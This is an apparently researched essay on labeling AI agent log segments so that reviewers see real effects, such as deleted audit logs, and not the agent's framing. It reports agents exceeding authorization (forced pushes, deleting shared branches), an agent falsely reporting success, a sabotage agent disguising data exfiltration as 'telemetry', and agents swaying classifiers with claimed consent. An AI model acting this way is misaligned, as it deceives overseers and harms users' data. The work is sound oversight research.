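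The last step needs a list of irreversible effects. Anthropic's documentation for auto mode is a useful starting point because it lists dozens of actions that the classifier blocks by default. One is irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, which would cover the audit logs in the disk-space run. Another is deleting files in a shared cache or temporary directory by age instead of by name, so auto mode might also have stopped the harmless deletion of the cache files. A long list can be a nuisance when it interrupts an agent's work, but an unnecessary entry in a label adds only a few words.

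Sometimes the command doesn't show what it deleted. Auto mode blocks a forced recursive delete if the target is a variable whose value the classifier can't find in the conversation. The agent can then run the command again with the full path written out. A labeler works after the fact and can't have the command rerun, so it should write "Deleted files at an unknown location" rather than guess. A labeler also has to keep track of moved files. If the agent moved the audit logs to a folder called "old_files" and then deleted the folder, a label based only on the second command would be "Deleted old_files", which omits the audit logs.

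### The procedure on the disk-space run

Suppose that the agent deletes the cache files with a script it has written, and that steps 5–8 look like this in the log:

| Step | What the log contains | What the procedure extracts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Writes a script called "cleanup.sh", with a comment about stale files | Nothing yet, because the script hasn't run |
| 6 | Runs the script, which deletes cache files over 7 days old and prints "Cleanup complete"; exit code 0 | Delete; cache files; over 7 days old |
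| 7 | Deletes files over 90 days old in the audit-log directory and prints nothing; exit code 0 | Delete; audit-log files; over 90 days old; irreversible |
| 8 | Checks free space | No change |

The label would be "Deleted cache files over 7 days old and audit-log files over 90 days old". A shorter label, "Deleted audit logs and cache files", would still include the important part. The procedure doesn't use the agent's message or the script's name, comment or output, all of which suggest "Cleanup".

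The label gives no file counts because the commands didn't print any. The log also doesn't show whether step 7 deleted anything, since a command that deletes files by age returns 0 even when no files match. "Ran a command to delete audit-log files over 90 days old" would be a safer label, though a reviewer would probably open the segment after reading either version.

The procedure also depends on recognizing the audit-log directory from its path, which is easy with a conventional path such as "/var/log/audit" but impossible with "/data/a3" unless something else in the log identifies the directory's contents.

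A language model would probably do some of the parsing, and it could reintroduce assumptions about purpose. It may well label a command that deletes old files "Cleaned up old files" even without seeing the agent's explanation. One precaution is to restrict the model to a fixed list of plain verbs, such as "delete", "overwrite", "move" and "send", while letting it name the objects freely.

### Where rule-based labelers would put a log deletion

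Rule-based labelers are fast and reproducible. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* analyzed 4,000 runs by coding agents in less than four minutes. But these labelers were built for studying how agents write and fix software, so their categories are stages of that work, and deleting audit logs doesn't fit naturally into any of them.

*AgentLens* sorts actions into Exploration, Implementation, Verification and Orchestration, which covers bookkeeping and reasoning steps. Labeling by tool name alone would put 70–80% of the actions into one category, because agents do so much through the terminal. Its seven rules are therefore also based on what the agent has already edited. Five software engineers and two language models labeled a sample of 200 actions. They reached consensus on 192, and the rule-based labels matched 93.8% of those.

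One of the rules labels commands that inspect files, including "find", as "Exploration" wherever they occur in the run, on the grounds that they only read information. "find" usually just lists files that meet some condition, but it also has an option to delete them. An agent selecting audit logs by age could easily use that option, and the rule, read literally, would label the deletion "Exploration".

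*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* uses three phases, Localization (finding the bug), Patching and Validation, plus a General category. Two of the researchers and GPT-5, an OpenAI model, separately decided which phases each kind of action could belong to. The two researchers resolved disagreements together, taking into account GPT-5's reasons for its choices. The system's graph of each run leaves out the thoughts of the agent that ran the commands.

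Its published rules would give the same loss of audit logs different labels depending on the command:

- Deleting the files with "find" would count as Localization.
- Emptying them by redirection would count as Patching, because the rules treat redirection as an edit.
- Deleting them with "rm", the ordinary delete command, would count as General unless a developer had assigned "rm" to a phase.

The third labeler comes from *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compares runs with and without a "skill", a short document of instructions for the agent. A finite state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules, divides each run into Orientation, Implementation, Validation, Debugging and Finalization. Finalization includes the closing actions after the tests have passed, so deleting logs at that point would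 probably be labeled "Finalization".

For the disk-space run, the label might be even less specific. When a run begins by executing commands instead of reading files, the state machine can fail to find any phases and label the whole run "Implementation", as it did for 16 of the 49 tasks. An agent investigating a full disk would very likely begin with commands, so all twelve steps could get that one label. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate the phases against human judgments. Their method also does use narration at a later stage, when it compares the agent's reasoning to match parts of the two runs.

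These labels don't inherit the agent's framing, but they are no more useful than "Cleanup" to someone looking for deleted logs. "Exploration" is arguably worse, because it suggests the agent changed nothing. The labels match those of human annotators 93.8% of the time, but a correct label doesn't help if it leaves out what the reviewer needs to know.

### A classifier that doesn't read the agent's explanations

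In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code already uses a classifier that judges commands without reading the agent's account of them. It allows or blocks actions before they run. Because the classifier decides permissions rather than writing labels, its results are only indirect evidence about labeling, but it applies the same kind of filtering at large scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on several plans would use auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting.

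Most shell commands and network requests need the classifier's approval, while read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to tool calls and the tools' outputs. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the software also leaves out read-only lookups and adds the project's file of standing instructions.

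Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the classifier judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said". Otherwise, the agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier, or that it definitely owned the files it was about to delete.

The outputs, by contrast, are left out because a file or web page can contain hostile instructions that a classifier might follow. A labeler that uses outputs to detect failures takes on some of this risk, since a web page could contain text telling it to label the segment "routine". Exit codes are safer when they are enough to detect the failure. Auto mode doesn't face quite the same choice, because it checks commands before they run, when there is no output yet.

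Anthropic also tested the classifier with the agent's messages and the tool results added to its input. Performance fell on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to affect the decision. The result supports removing narration, but not conclusively, because Anthropic added the messages and tool results together, so the test doesn't show which caused the drop. Anthropic also gives no figures for the difference.

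When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. A permission system needs the user's request to determine what the user authorized. A labeler can describe a deletion without the request, but would need it to mark the deletion as a side effect.

### What the error rates imply for labels

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it would block the action, the classifier looks at the same evidence again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on real tool calls by its employees, real overeager actions and synthetic attempts to leak data:

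| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let through more dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the most relevant to the disk-space run, because deleting the audit logs to free space is overeager in much the same way. But it amounts to about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In a later study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands.

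A labeler might do better than the 17% suggests. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites a project's shared history), but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. A labeler doesn't have to decide whether the user consented. It could have correctly written "Force-pushed over the pull request's history" and left the reviewer to decide whether that was acceptable.

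An incident from Anthropic's internal log shows how a request can also affect a label. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project that can exist on the user's computer, on a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by name pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic cites this as an example of what auto mode should block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies.

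In this case the mild wording came from the user's request, so a segmenter could ignore everything the agent wrote and still label the segment "Cleaned up old branches". Labeling from the commands would give "Deleted branches on the shared server whose names matched a pattern". The words "on the shared server" matter most here, since the user might well have wanted the same deletion on their own computer.

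This is a good reason to keep the user's request out of the step that writes the label. The labeler can describe the commands first, and a separate step can compare that description with the request. This would also reduce the risk from claims of authorization in the task prompt, like the one in Setia and colleagues' experiment.

### The same command in different states

A labeler can read a command correctly and still not know what it did. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned of a similar problem, in which auto mode's classifier might allow a risky action if it didn't have enough context about the user's environment.

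The command "git reset --hard" can return a project's files to the last version saved in the project's history. This may lose nothing if all the changes have been saved there, but it can destroy a day's work if the developer hasn't saved it. The text of the command is the same in both cases, so a label such as "Reset the project to its last saved version" would be equally accurate in both, and a reviewer couldn't tell from it whether anything was lost.

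According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code software itself now runs "git status" before a command that would discard unsaved work, such as "git reset --hard" or the forced delete "rm -rf". This lists changes that the developer hasn't yet committed to the project's history, including new files that git isn't tracking yet, even if the project's settings normally hide them. The software then passes the classifier a note of whether there are any such changes, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of the project.

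Auto mode also checks where code is going before the agent uploads it. Anthropic explains that the same upload can be routine if it goes to a team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one. A label should therefore include the destination and, if possible, who can see it.

Some evidence suggests that context of this kind helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding runs. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, including the state of the project and whether a repository was public. Its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the attacks Apollo had shared.

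Checking git status works only for files in a git project, and it wouldn't reveal what a script was about to delete. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which the user asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild the software, and the agent runs "make clean && make". The "make clean" part follows instructions in the project's Makefile. In one project those instructions delete only the build files, but in the other they also delete the source code and the project's history.

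One test of this problem used 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request, command and project files, but the command ran a tool that was harmful in one task and harmless in the other. The harmful version deleted or overwrote a file that it should have left alone. Approval systems that relied on text tended to block both versions or neither.

Wu and colleagues' system runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gives a model a report of the effects before deciding whether to keep them. With this system, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35.3–94.1% for six existing systems. It blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. One of the six was auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result may not carry over to Anthropic's setup. Compared with relying on text, using predicted effects reduced harm but not false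 alarms, while using observed effects reduced both.

These were decisions about permission, but a labeler that guesses effects from a command could make the same mistakes. It might label both builds "Removed build files", hiding the loss of source code in one project, or warn about deleted source code in both, which would be false for the other.

A labeler could solve the problem by reading the Makefile's commands if the log included them. Wu and colleagues also hid harmful behavior in compiled programs, which aren't readable as text. For those, the log might contain only the program's name and an exit code of 0, so a labeler could honestly write no more than "Ran the project's build tool". The labeler would have to compare the files before and after the command to find out that the source code was gone.

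## Checks of a label against the state of the environment

Comparing the environment before and after a segment can test the segment's label, whether the label came from the agent's narration or its commands.

The comparison produces a state diff. If S₀ is the environment state before some piece of work and S₁ is the state afterward, then

Diff(S₀, S₁) = (added, deleted, updated)

An item is added if it exists only in S₁, deleted if it exists only in S₀, and updated if it exists in both with different contents. The diff for steps 5–8 of the disk-space run contains 240 deletions (212 cache files and 28 audit-log files) and no additions or updates.

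The diff program has to match each item across the two snapshots, usually by a file's path or a database record's key. If the agent had moved the audit logs to another folder instead of deleting them, a diff based on paths would list 28 deletions and 28 additions. Comparing hashes, short codes computed from the files' contents, would show that the files had only moved.

### Assertions and the closed-world rule

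Benchmark developers already use state diffs to score whole runs. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested agents on 224 office tasks in replicas of Slack (messaging), Box (file storage), Linear (project tracking) and Google Calendar. Every run starts from an identical copy of a prepared database. The software sends all the agent's network requests to the replicas, copies the database tables before and after the run, and compares the copies.

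Each task comes with assertions about the diff. An assertion specifies a type of change (added, deleted or updated), a table, conditions that the record must meet, and the expected number of matching records. In one task, the user has two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent must delete the copy misfiled in the root folder and tag the other one "Latin_America". Suitable assertions would require one file deleted from the root folder and one new tag on the remaining file.

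Assertions alone would not catch an agent that did all this and also deleted an unrelated folder. Pysklo and colleagues therefore add a closed-world rule, which requires every change in the diff either to match an assertion or to involve only fields that the task explicitly ignores, such as the time of the last update. Any other change counts as a side effect, and the agent scores zero on the task even if it satisfied every assertion.

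The closed-world rule doesn't require anyone to predict the harm. It treats an unexpected deletion as a side effect because no assertion mentions it, whereas a list of irreversible effects helps only if its author thought of the relevant effect.

The assertions also catch reports of work that the agent never did. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organize files into a "hub", a feature that Box had recently introduced. The model had no documentation for it, so it tried a different feature, got empty responses and reported success anyway. An inherited label might be "Organized the research hub", but the diff would contain no hub.

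### Comparison with a golden state

Another way to score a run is to specify the correct final state of the environment. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) does this with Thinkingbox, a test environment for agents that handle support requests at five fictional companies. Each of its 507 tasks has a golden state, the correct final content of the company's databases. A program compares the actual final state with the golden state field by field and reports wrong values, missing records and extra records. The agent can take any route to the golden state.

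In one type of task, an employee asks to join the remaining onboarding courses. The agent must add only the missing courses and leave the support ticket pending until the employee has completed them. If it closes the ticket immediately, the comparison shows the wrong ticket status. A label such as "Enrolled the employee in the remaining courses" would be true but would omit the closed ticket.

A golden state works as a check only when a request has one right outcome, so Li and colleagues excluded requests with several defensible resolutions. Their results also don't measure how honestly agents described their work, because in 477 of the tasks an agent that makes the right changes passes even if it tells the user something false about those changes.

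### From scoring tasks to checking labels

Nobody writes assertions or a golden state for a segment of an ordinary run, because nobody knows beforehand exactly what the agent will need to do. But a label is a claim about what changed, so a program can test the diff against the label instead. This checks whether the label accounts for what the agent did, not whether the agent did the right thing. The method is adapted from the benchmarks, and no published study seems to have tried it on segment labels.

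The procedure would be:

1. Take a snapshot at the start of the run and at every segment boundary.
2. Compute the diff for each segment, Dᵢ = Diff(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ).
3. List the changes that the label implies. Call this set C(Lᵢ).
4. Flag every change in Dᵢ that is not in C(Lᵢ).
5. Flag every claim in the label that has no matching change in Dᵢ.

Suppose the label for steps 5–8 is "Deleted cache files". The diff shows 240 deleted files, but only 212 are cache files. The program flags the other 28, and the reviewer learns that they were audit logs. A segmenter could then correct the label to "Deleted cache files and audit-log files".

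The last step catches the opposite mistake. If the label were "Deleted cache files and compressed the audit logs", the program would look for compressed copies of the logs and find none.

Step 3 is the hardest because a program can't compare an English phrase with a list of paths. Something has to decide which files count as cache files, and a language model might interpret the label generously to make it fit. The segmenter could first write an assertion in the four-part form that Pysklo and colleagues use (deletions, of files, in the cache directory, 212 of them). A template could then turn the assertion into the sentence the reviewer reads, so the sentence would always agree with the tested claim, though the labels might be a little stiff.

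A flag means only that the label is incomplete. The user may have asked the agent to delete the audit logs, in which case the agent did nothing wrong, but a reviewer still needs the label to mention the deletion.

### Labels that cannot fail

The procedure only works for labels that are specific enough to be wrong, so it doesn't work for "Cleanup". Any deletion could be part of a cleanup, so the label covers all 240 deletions and the program flags nothing. It would also flag nothing if the agent had deleted the customer database.

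| Label for steps 5–8 | Deletions covered | Deletions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Deleted cache files" | 212 | 28 |
| "Deleted cache files and audit-log files" | 240 | 0 |
| "Deleted 240 files" | 240 | 0 |
| "Cleanup" | 240 | 0 |

This creates a bad incentive. If a developer compares segmenters by how often their labels pass, the segmenter that calls everything "Cleanup" will win.

Requiring a label to name each kind of data the agent deleted is better than requiring only a number, because "Deleted 240 files" can be accurate without showing the reviewer that the files included audit logs. The program could group the deletions by directory and require a separate assertion for each group, although someone would have to decide how finely to divide the directories.

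A developer can test whether a label is specific enough by altering the diff and repeating the check. For example, if the program replaces one deleted cache file in the list with an encryption key, "Deleted cache files and audit-log files" correctly fails. "Deleted 240 files" and "Cleanup" still pass, so they are too vague.

### Letting code make the comparison

An experiment in *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that checking a label against the diff with code is more reliable than asking a language model whether they match, although asking a model is simpler. The benchmark records the agents' tool calls, the logs that services keep of the requests they receive, and a snapshot of the environment after the run. Some tasks forbid certain actions, and a program searches the tool calls and service logs for violations.

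Ye and colleagues gave a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the full transcript of each run and the source code of the grading program. The judge still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program had found, and it sometimes made excuses for the agent's actions. When the researchers added the complete service logs, the judge missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The logs didn't help because the judge already had enough information to find the violations but failed to apply the rule.

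The program found all 27 violations by definition, so the comparison doesn't show how many it missed. Gemini 3 Flash is also no longer a strong model, and the judge gave verdicts on runs instead of checking labels. But ordinary code matches 240 paths against a pattern perfectly and with little compute, so there isn't much reason to use a model for that. A model is more useful for writing the assertion and explaining the flagged changes.

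### Side effects in successful runs

Checking labels is worthwhile only if agents fairly often do something beyond what a natural label would mention. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. It introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user authorized. Any other successful change counts as unauthorized, except marking an email as read when the agent has also acted on it.

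SABench applies the closed-world rule to recorded actions instead of snapshots. A program extracts every successful change from the agent's tool calls and replays them on a copy of the starting state to see whether the agent met the goal. It then compares each change with the list of authorized changes.

Of 2,211 runs by agents based on 11 models, 15.2% included an unauthorized side effect. Among runs in which the agent met its goal, the figure was 12.8%.

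The second figure represents 252 runs. In 192 of them the request was ambiguous, so the agent should have asked a question before changing anything, and the benchmark automatically counted the goal as met. On the tasks with clear requests, 4.1% of the runs that met their goal had an unauthorized side effect. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current agents may do better.

The 4.1% figure is probably the more relevant one for segment labels. In one of the clear tasks, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about an API timeout. Agents based on four of the 11 models replied to the client and also added a comment to a linked internal ticket. "Replied to the client's complaint" would be a natural label for these actions, and checking it against the state of the environment would flag the comment.

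The check would miss most of the problems in the ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. If the agent picks one and forwards it, the label "Forwarded Alice's Q3 Plan email" describes the only change to the environment. The label is accurate, but the reviewer has no sign that the agent guessed.

People also disagree about what a user has authorized. When three annotators judged 106 changes from SABench tasks, they reached a clear majority on only 78, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. A label check avoids this disagreement because it doesn't depend on what the user authorized.

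### What frequent snapshots require

The procedure requires snapshots at segment boundaries, but a segmenter usually divides a run after it has finished, so nobody knows where the boundaries will be while the agent is working. The practical solution is to take a snapshot after every tool call that might change the environment and later use the ones that fall on boundaries.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, show what this involves. Planarian is a system that saves an agent's environment between tool calls so that the agent or user can return to an earlier point. Several conditions have to hold:

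- The agent's local commands must run in a sandbox, so that the system knows which files and processes to save.
- Nothing may change while the system takes a snapshot. Planarian waits for running tool calls to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the processes in the sandbox.
- The agent's requests to outside services must pass through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service. Most services can't produce a snapshot on demand.
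- Nobody else may be changing the part of the service that the agent can read or modify.

Guo and colleagues built a database proxy that saves the old contents of records before a command changes or deletes them, then notes which records the command affected. All of this happens in a single transaction, so either every part takes effect or none does. The proxy rejects requests it could not undo. Its notes are meant for reversing changes, but they are very close to a state diff and could serve as one.

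Planarian's snapshots add little time. With a snapshot after every tool call, Planarian added 1% to the completion time of nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% to that of 16 software build and configuration tasks. Saving a complete copy each time added 20% and 59%, respectively. On 50 database tasks with the proxy, Planarian added 3%. It is fast because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot and does much of the saving while the agent waits for the language model to respond.

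Planarian's file snapshots share data with the live files instead of copying it, so when the agent deletes a file, its data stays on the disk for as long as an earlier snapshot refers to it. If the snapshots in the disk-space run were on the full disk, deleting 2.1 GB of cache files would free almost no space, and the nightly job might fail again.

A label check needs only a record that the deleted files existed, not their contents. A list of paths, sizes and hashes would be enough to count the 28 audit logs, though not to restore them, and the system could store that list on another machine.

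An even smaller record, such as a single hash, may not be enough. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents that operate Android phones. After each step, it computes one hash from the size, owner and modification time of the phone's system files. If the hash changes, a file has changed, even if nothing was visible on the screen. This is a good alarm, but it doesn't show which file changed. On the server, the hash would change whether the agent deleted the cache, the audit logs or both, so the check needs a separate entry for each file.

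### Effects that leave no trace in the diff

A diff can't include a deleted file if nobody recorded that the file existed, which was the problem for the state judge in Setia and colleagues' experiment. The first snapshot therefore has to come before the agent starts. If the run is already over, a recent backup may work instead, although the diff will also include any other changes made since the backup.

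A more protective approach delays the changes themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that lists the files created, deleted and modified after each command. It holds the changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, so the originals are still there when someone reads the list. The system was tested on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly destroyed something, such as source files or documentation. Without YoloFS, none of the agents reliably prevented the damage.

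An agent can also make a change and undo it within the same segment. Suppose it turns off a firewall in step 6 and turns it back on in step 8. The diff between the snapshots before step 5 and after step 8 doesn't include either change, although the server was exposed until step 8. The self-removing edit by Claude Mythos Preview would be missing from such a diff too.

Snapshots after every tool call would catch the firewall change, because it lasted through step 7. They would miss a script that turned the firewall off and on again in one call. The developer needs a log of individual changes from the operating system or the service to catch that. SABench works from individual changes, so it still counts an unauthorized change that the agent later reverses, provided the change and the reversal appear as separate tool calls.

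Some actions take effect only after the segment ends. If an agent schedules a job to delete old audit logs every night, the diff at the end of the segment contains only a new entry in the server's schedule, which could look like routine configuration. A label should therefore describe what the job will do, for example "Scheduled a nightly deletion of old audit logs". A snapshot taken the next day would show that the files were gone, but the program would need a record of which job deleted them to link the deletion to the right segment.

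A similar problem occurs when the agent starts a slow process in the background. If the process continues past the segment boundary, its deletions appear in the next segment's diff and the program flags the wrong label. Recording which command started each process would fix this.

Every diff also has a limited scope, like the git-status check in Anthropic's auto mode. Pysklo and colleagues can compare everything because their agents have access only to replicas, but an agent doing real work may send email, change a cloud service or upload a file. A developer can route those requests through a proxy and block any that bypass it. The summary should list any services the check doesn't cover, because a reviewer may otherwise take an empty list of flags to mean that nothing else happened.

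### Reads and disclosures

A diff usually won't show that an agent read a file or told the user a secret. If the agent had read the audit logs and pasted passwords from them into its final message, the server would be unchanged.

In 30 of the 507 tasks in Thinkingbox (Li et al.), the right final state isn't enough to show that the agent behaved correctly. For example, an agent at a fictional hotel company must not reveal a hotel's confidential classification. For these tasks, a model judge also checks the agent's final response, and the agent has to pass both the state check and the response check. The response check covers what the agent told the user, but checking a label would also require records of which files the agent read and what it sent elsewhere.

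Sun and colleagues likewise combine rules with a model. Their rules compare the file hashes and search the screen for sensitive text such as card numbers. A model judge checks the screen and the agent's actions for problems that depend on context, such as a privacy leak. The system labels a run unsafe if either the rules or the judge detects a problem.

The test covered 204 phone runs, half of them unsafe. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, adding rules raised accuracy from 60.2% to 71.7%. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 60.8%, because the combination caught more unsafe runs but also raised more false alarms. The test doesn't show how much the file hashes contributed. The verdicts were on whole runs, and the models are now old. The method also requires access to the phone's system data, which Android provides but Apple's iOS largely doesn't.

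### Changes that the agent did not make

A diff shows that something changed between two snapshots, but not what caused the change. Many servers delete old logs on a schedule. If this happened during step 7, the diff would include deleted audit logs even if the agent had touched only the cache. The program would then flag the label "Deleted cache files" even though it was accurate, and a segmenter that corrected the label would blame the agent for the server's deletion.

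The benchmarks avoid this by giving each agent its own copy of the environment. Planarian's assumption that nobody else is changing the same data has the same purpose. On a shared server, the best remedy is a log of which process made each change, so that the program can keep only the changes made by the agent's processes. Without such a log, the developer could compare the diff with one from a similar period when no agent was running, which would at least identify the changes that happen regularly anyway.

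Even an agent's own changes can be too many to read. Rerunning the nightly job in steps 9–12 might create thousands of temporary files and update the modification times of thousands more. If the label is "Reran the nightly job", a strict closed-world rule would flag every change that the label doesn't explicitly cover, and a reviewer would soon stop reading the flags.

A check can exempt some changes, as Pysklo and colleagues do with lists of ignored fields and SABench does with an exception for emails marked as read. These exceptions can be narrow. When *Task Success Is Not Enough* tried a more generous rule for bookkeeping, it removed only 12 of 421 unauthorized changes from the count. On a server, the developer could also group similar changes, so that 3,000 new temporary files appear as a single line.

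Exceptions can easily hide changes that the check should catch. Log files change constantly, so a developer who is tired of flags will be tempted to ignore the whole log directory. The program would then miss the 28 deleted audit logs, and the label "Deleted cache files" would pass. It would be much safer to ignore new lines in log files but always flag a deleted or shortened log.

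## How purpose and effect can be shown to reviewers

"Deleted 212 cache files and 28 audit-log files" is an accurate label for steps 5–8 of the disk-space run, and a diff would confirm it. But the label doesn't explain why the agent deleted them. A developer has to decide whether to add the agent's stated reason, and how to keep a reviewer from mistaking that reason for a fact.

### What a label loses without a purpose

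Reasons make a run easier to follow, and software developers seem to want them. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) examined 80,000 pull requests and found that developers valued a stated purpose because it preserves the rationale for a change.

A label that gives only the effect can also make routine work look alarming. An agent that rebuilds a program may first delete thousands of generated files. "Deleted 3,000 files" could worry a reviewer, who would probably skip the segment if the label added "before rebuilding them".

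Some intentions leave no trace in the environment state. Suppose the agent opens the audit logs and writes that it is checking whether they record its own earlier mistake. Nothing on the server changes, and the label "Read the audit logs" sounds like ordinary troubleshooting. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that safety-relevant behavior often appears in an agent's reasoning before any action.

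The name of an action can also be misleading. In hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, one agent called the tool for submitting answers about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, typically to write that it couldn't help with the task. A labeler that used only the tool's name would report thousands of attempted answers.

### What a reassuring description does to reviewers

Including a purpose is risky because a plausible one can stop a reviewer from looking further. The closest experiment, in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), used emails instead of agent logs. Professional security analysts each sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. A control group of 52 worked without AI, while another 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation.

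The agent's real verdicts were all correct, so Bono planted some false ones. Each analyst received one malicious email that Bono had marked as harmless, with an explanation that fitted its content. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

| | Control group | Group with AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails missed when the AI verdict was "harmless" | 17% | 46% |
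| Harmless emails called malicious when the AI verdict was "harmless" | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless emails called malicious when the AI verdict was "malicious" | 48% | 54% |

The reassuring verdicts prevented many false alarms but made analysts far more likely to miss a real attack. False verdicts of "malicious" made no significant difference, apparently because analysts investigated those emails themselves. If reviewers of agent logs behave similarly, a label that is too mild will do more harm than one that is too alarming.

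A segment label is weaker than these verdicts, though. Bono told the analysts that "harmless" verdicts were about 95% correct, which gave them good reason to rely on those verdicts. The experiment also doesn't separate the explanation's effect from the verdict's, and the analysts with AI received the emails in a different order than those without it. Microsoft, which makes the agent, ran the study.

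Evidence from code review is less direct. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, asked 72 computer science students to accept or reject automatically generated fixes for security flaws. They then told the students that some fixes came from a specialized security tool, which was true for one group and false for the other. Students switched to those fixes significantly more often after hearing this, whether or not the fixes were correct.

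In *Coding With "Enemy"*, 107 developers built an online shop with coding agents that had secret instructions to send personal data to an outside address. The newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports in *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* that 94% of those working without an automated monitor failed to stop the agent. One agent described its data-sending function as "real-time internal telemetry", and the developer accepted this without further questions. But the study didn't vary the agents' descriptions, and many developers may have missed the sabotage because they hardly read the code.

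None of these experiments gave reviewers the same agent log with different segment labels. They make it plausible that the label "Cleanup" would lead people to miss the deleted audit logs, but they don't show how often that would happen.

### Permission prompts and fatigue

Accurate wording may not help a reviewer who has stopped reading it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both consider approval fatigue a core weakness of confirmation prompts. Users who see too many prompts start approving actions without scrutiny.

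In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

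The study tested permission prompts, not labels. It comes from the maker of Claude Code, which used the results to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the study measured the decline over a session by comparing different people.

Even so, the result is a warning for anyone designing labels. Most of the testers approved the command although they could see its exact text. An accurate label could easily go unnoticed among hundreds of similar lines.

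According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of single permission requests. This could mean that people engage more with a purpose and an overall approach than with isolated commands, which would be a reason to include the purpose in a label. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and most single commands are probably safe, so the two rates don't show that people are better at detecting danger in plans.

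### Three label designs

Steps 5–8 of the disk-space run could appear in a summary in any of these forms:

| Design | What the reviewer reads | Words | Model calls per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect only | "Deleted 212 cache files and 28 audit-log files" | 8 | 1 |
| Effect first, purpose attributed | "Deleted 212 cache files and 28 audit-log files; agent's stated purpose: clean up old files" | 15 | 1–2 |
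| Two fields and a flag | "Effects: Deleted 212 cache files and 28 audit-log files. Agent's account: Cleaned up old files. Flag: audit logs missing from account" | 21 | 2–3 |

The call count for each design includes one call for a model to describe the effects. Filling in a template from a diff instead would remove that call.

A label that states only the effect of the agent's actions is the shortest option and takes the least work to produce, and it keeps out the agent's framing. Its main drawback is false alarms, because the reviewer can't tell a routine deletion from a strange one.

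Comparing an action's effects with what the user asked for may reduce false alarms more safely than adding the agent's purpose. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks an agent's actions against the user's restrictions, such as an instruction to send an auditor only summary totals. It raised false alerts in 5 of 120 harmless cases. When they removed the comparison with the user's restrictions, false alerts rose to 15, and the number of violations caught, out of 80 that depended on several steps, fell from 69 to 30.

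The monitor made no calls to a language model and typically took 24 milliseconds per check, but it needs complete and trustworthy records of the agent's actions. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it.

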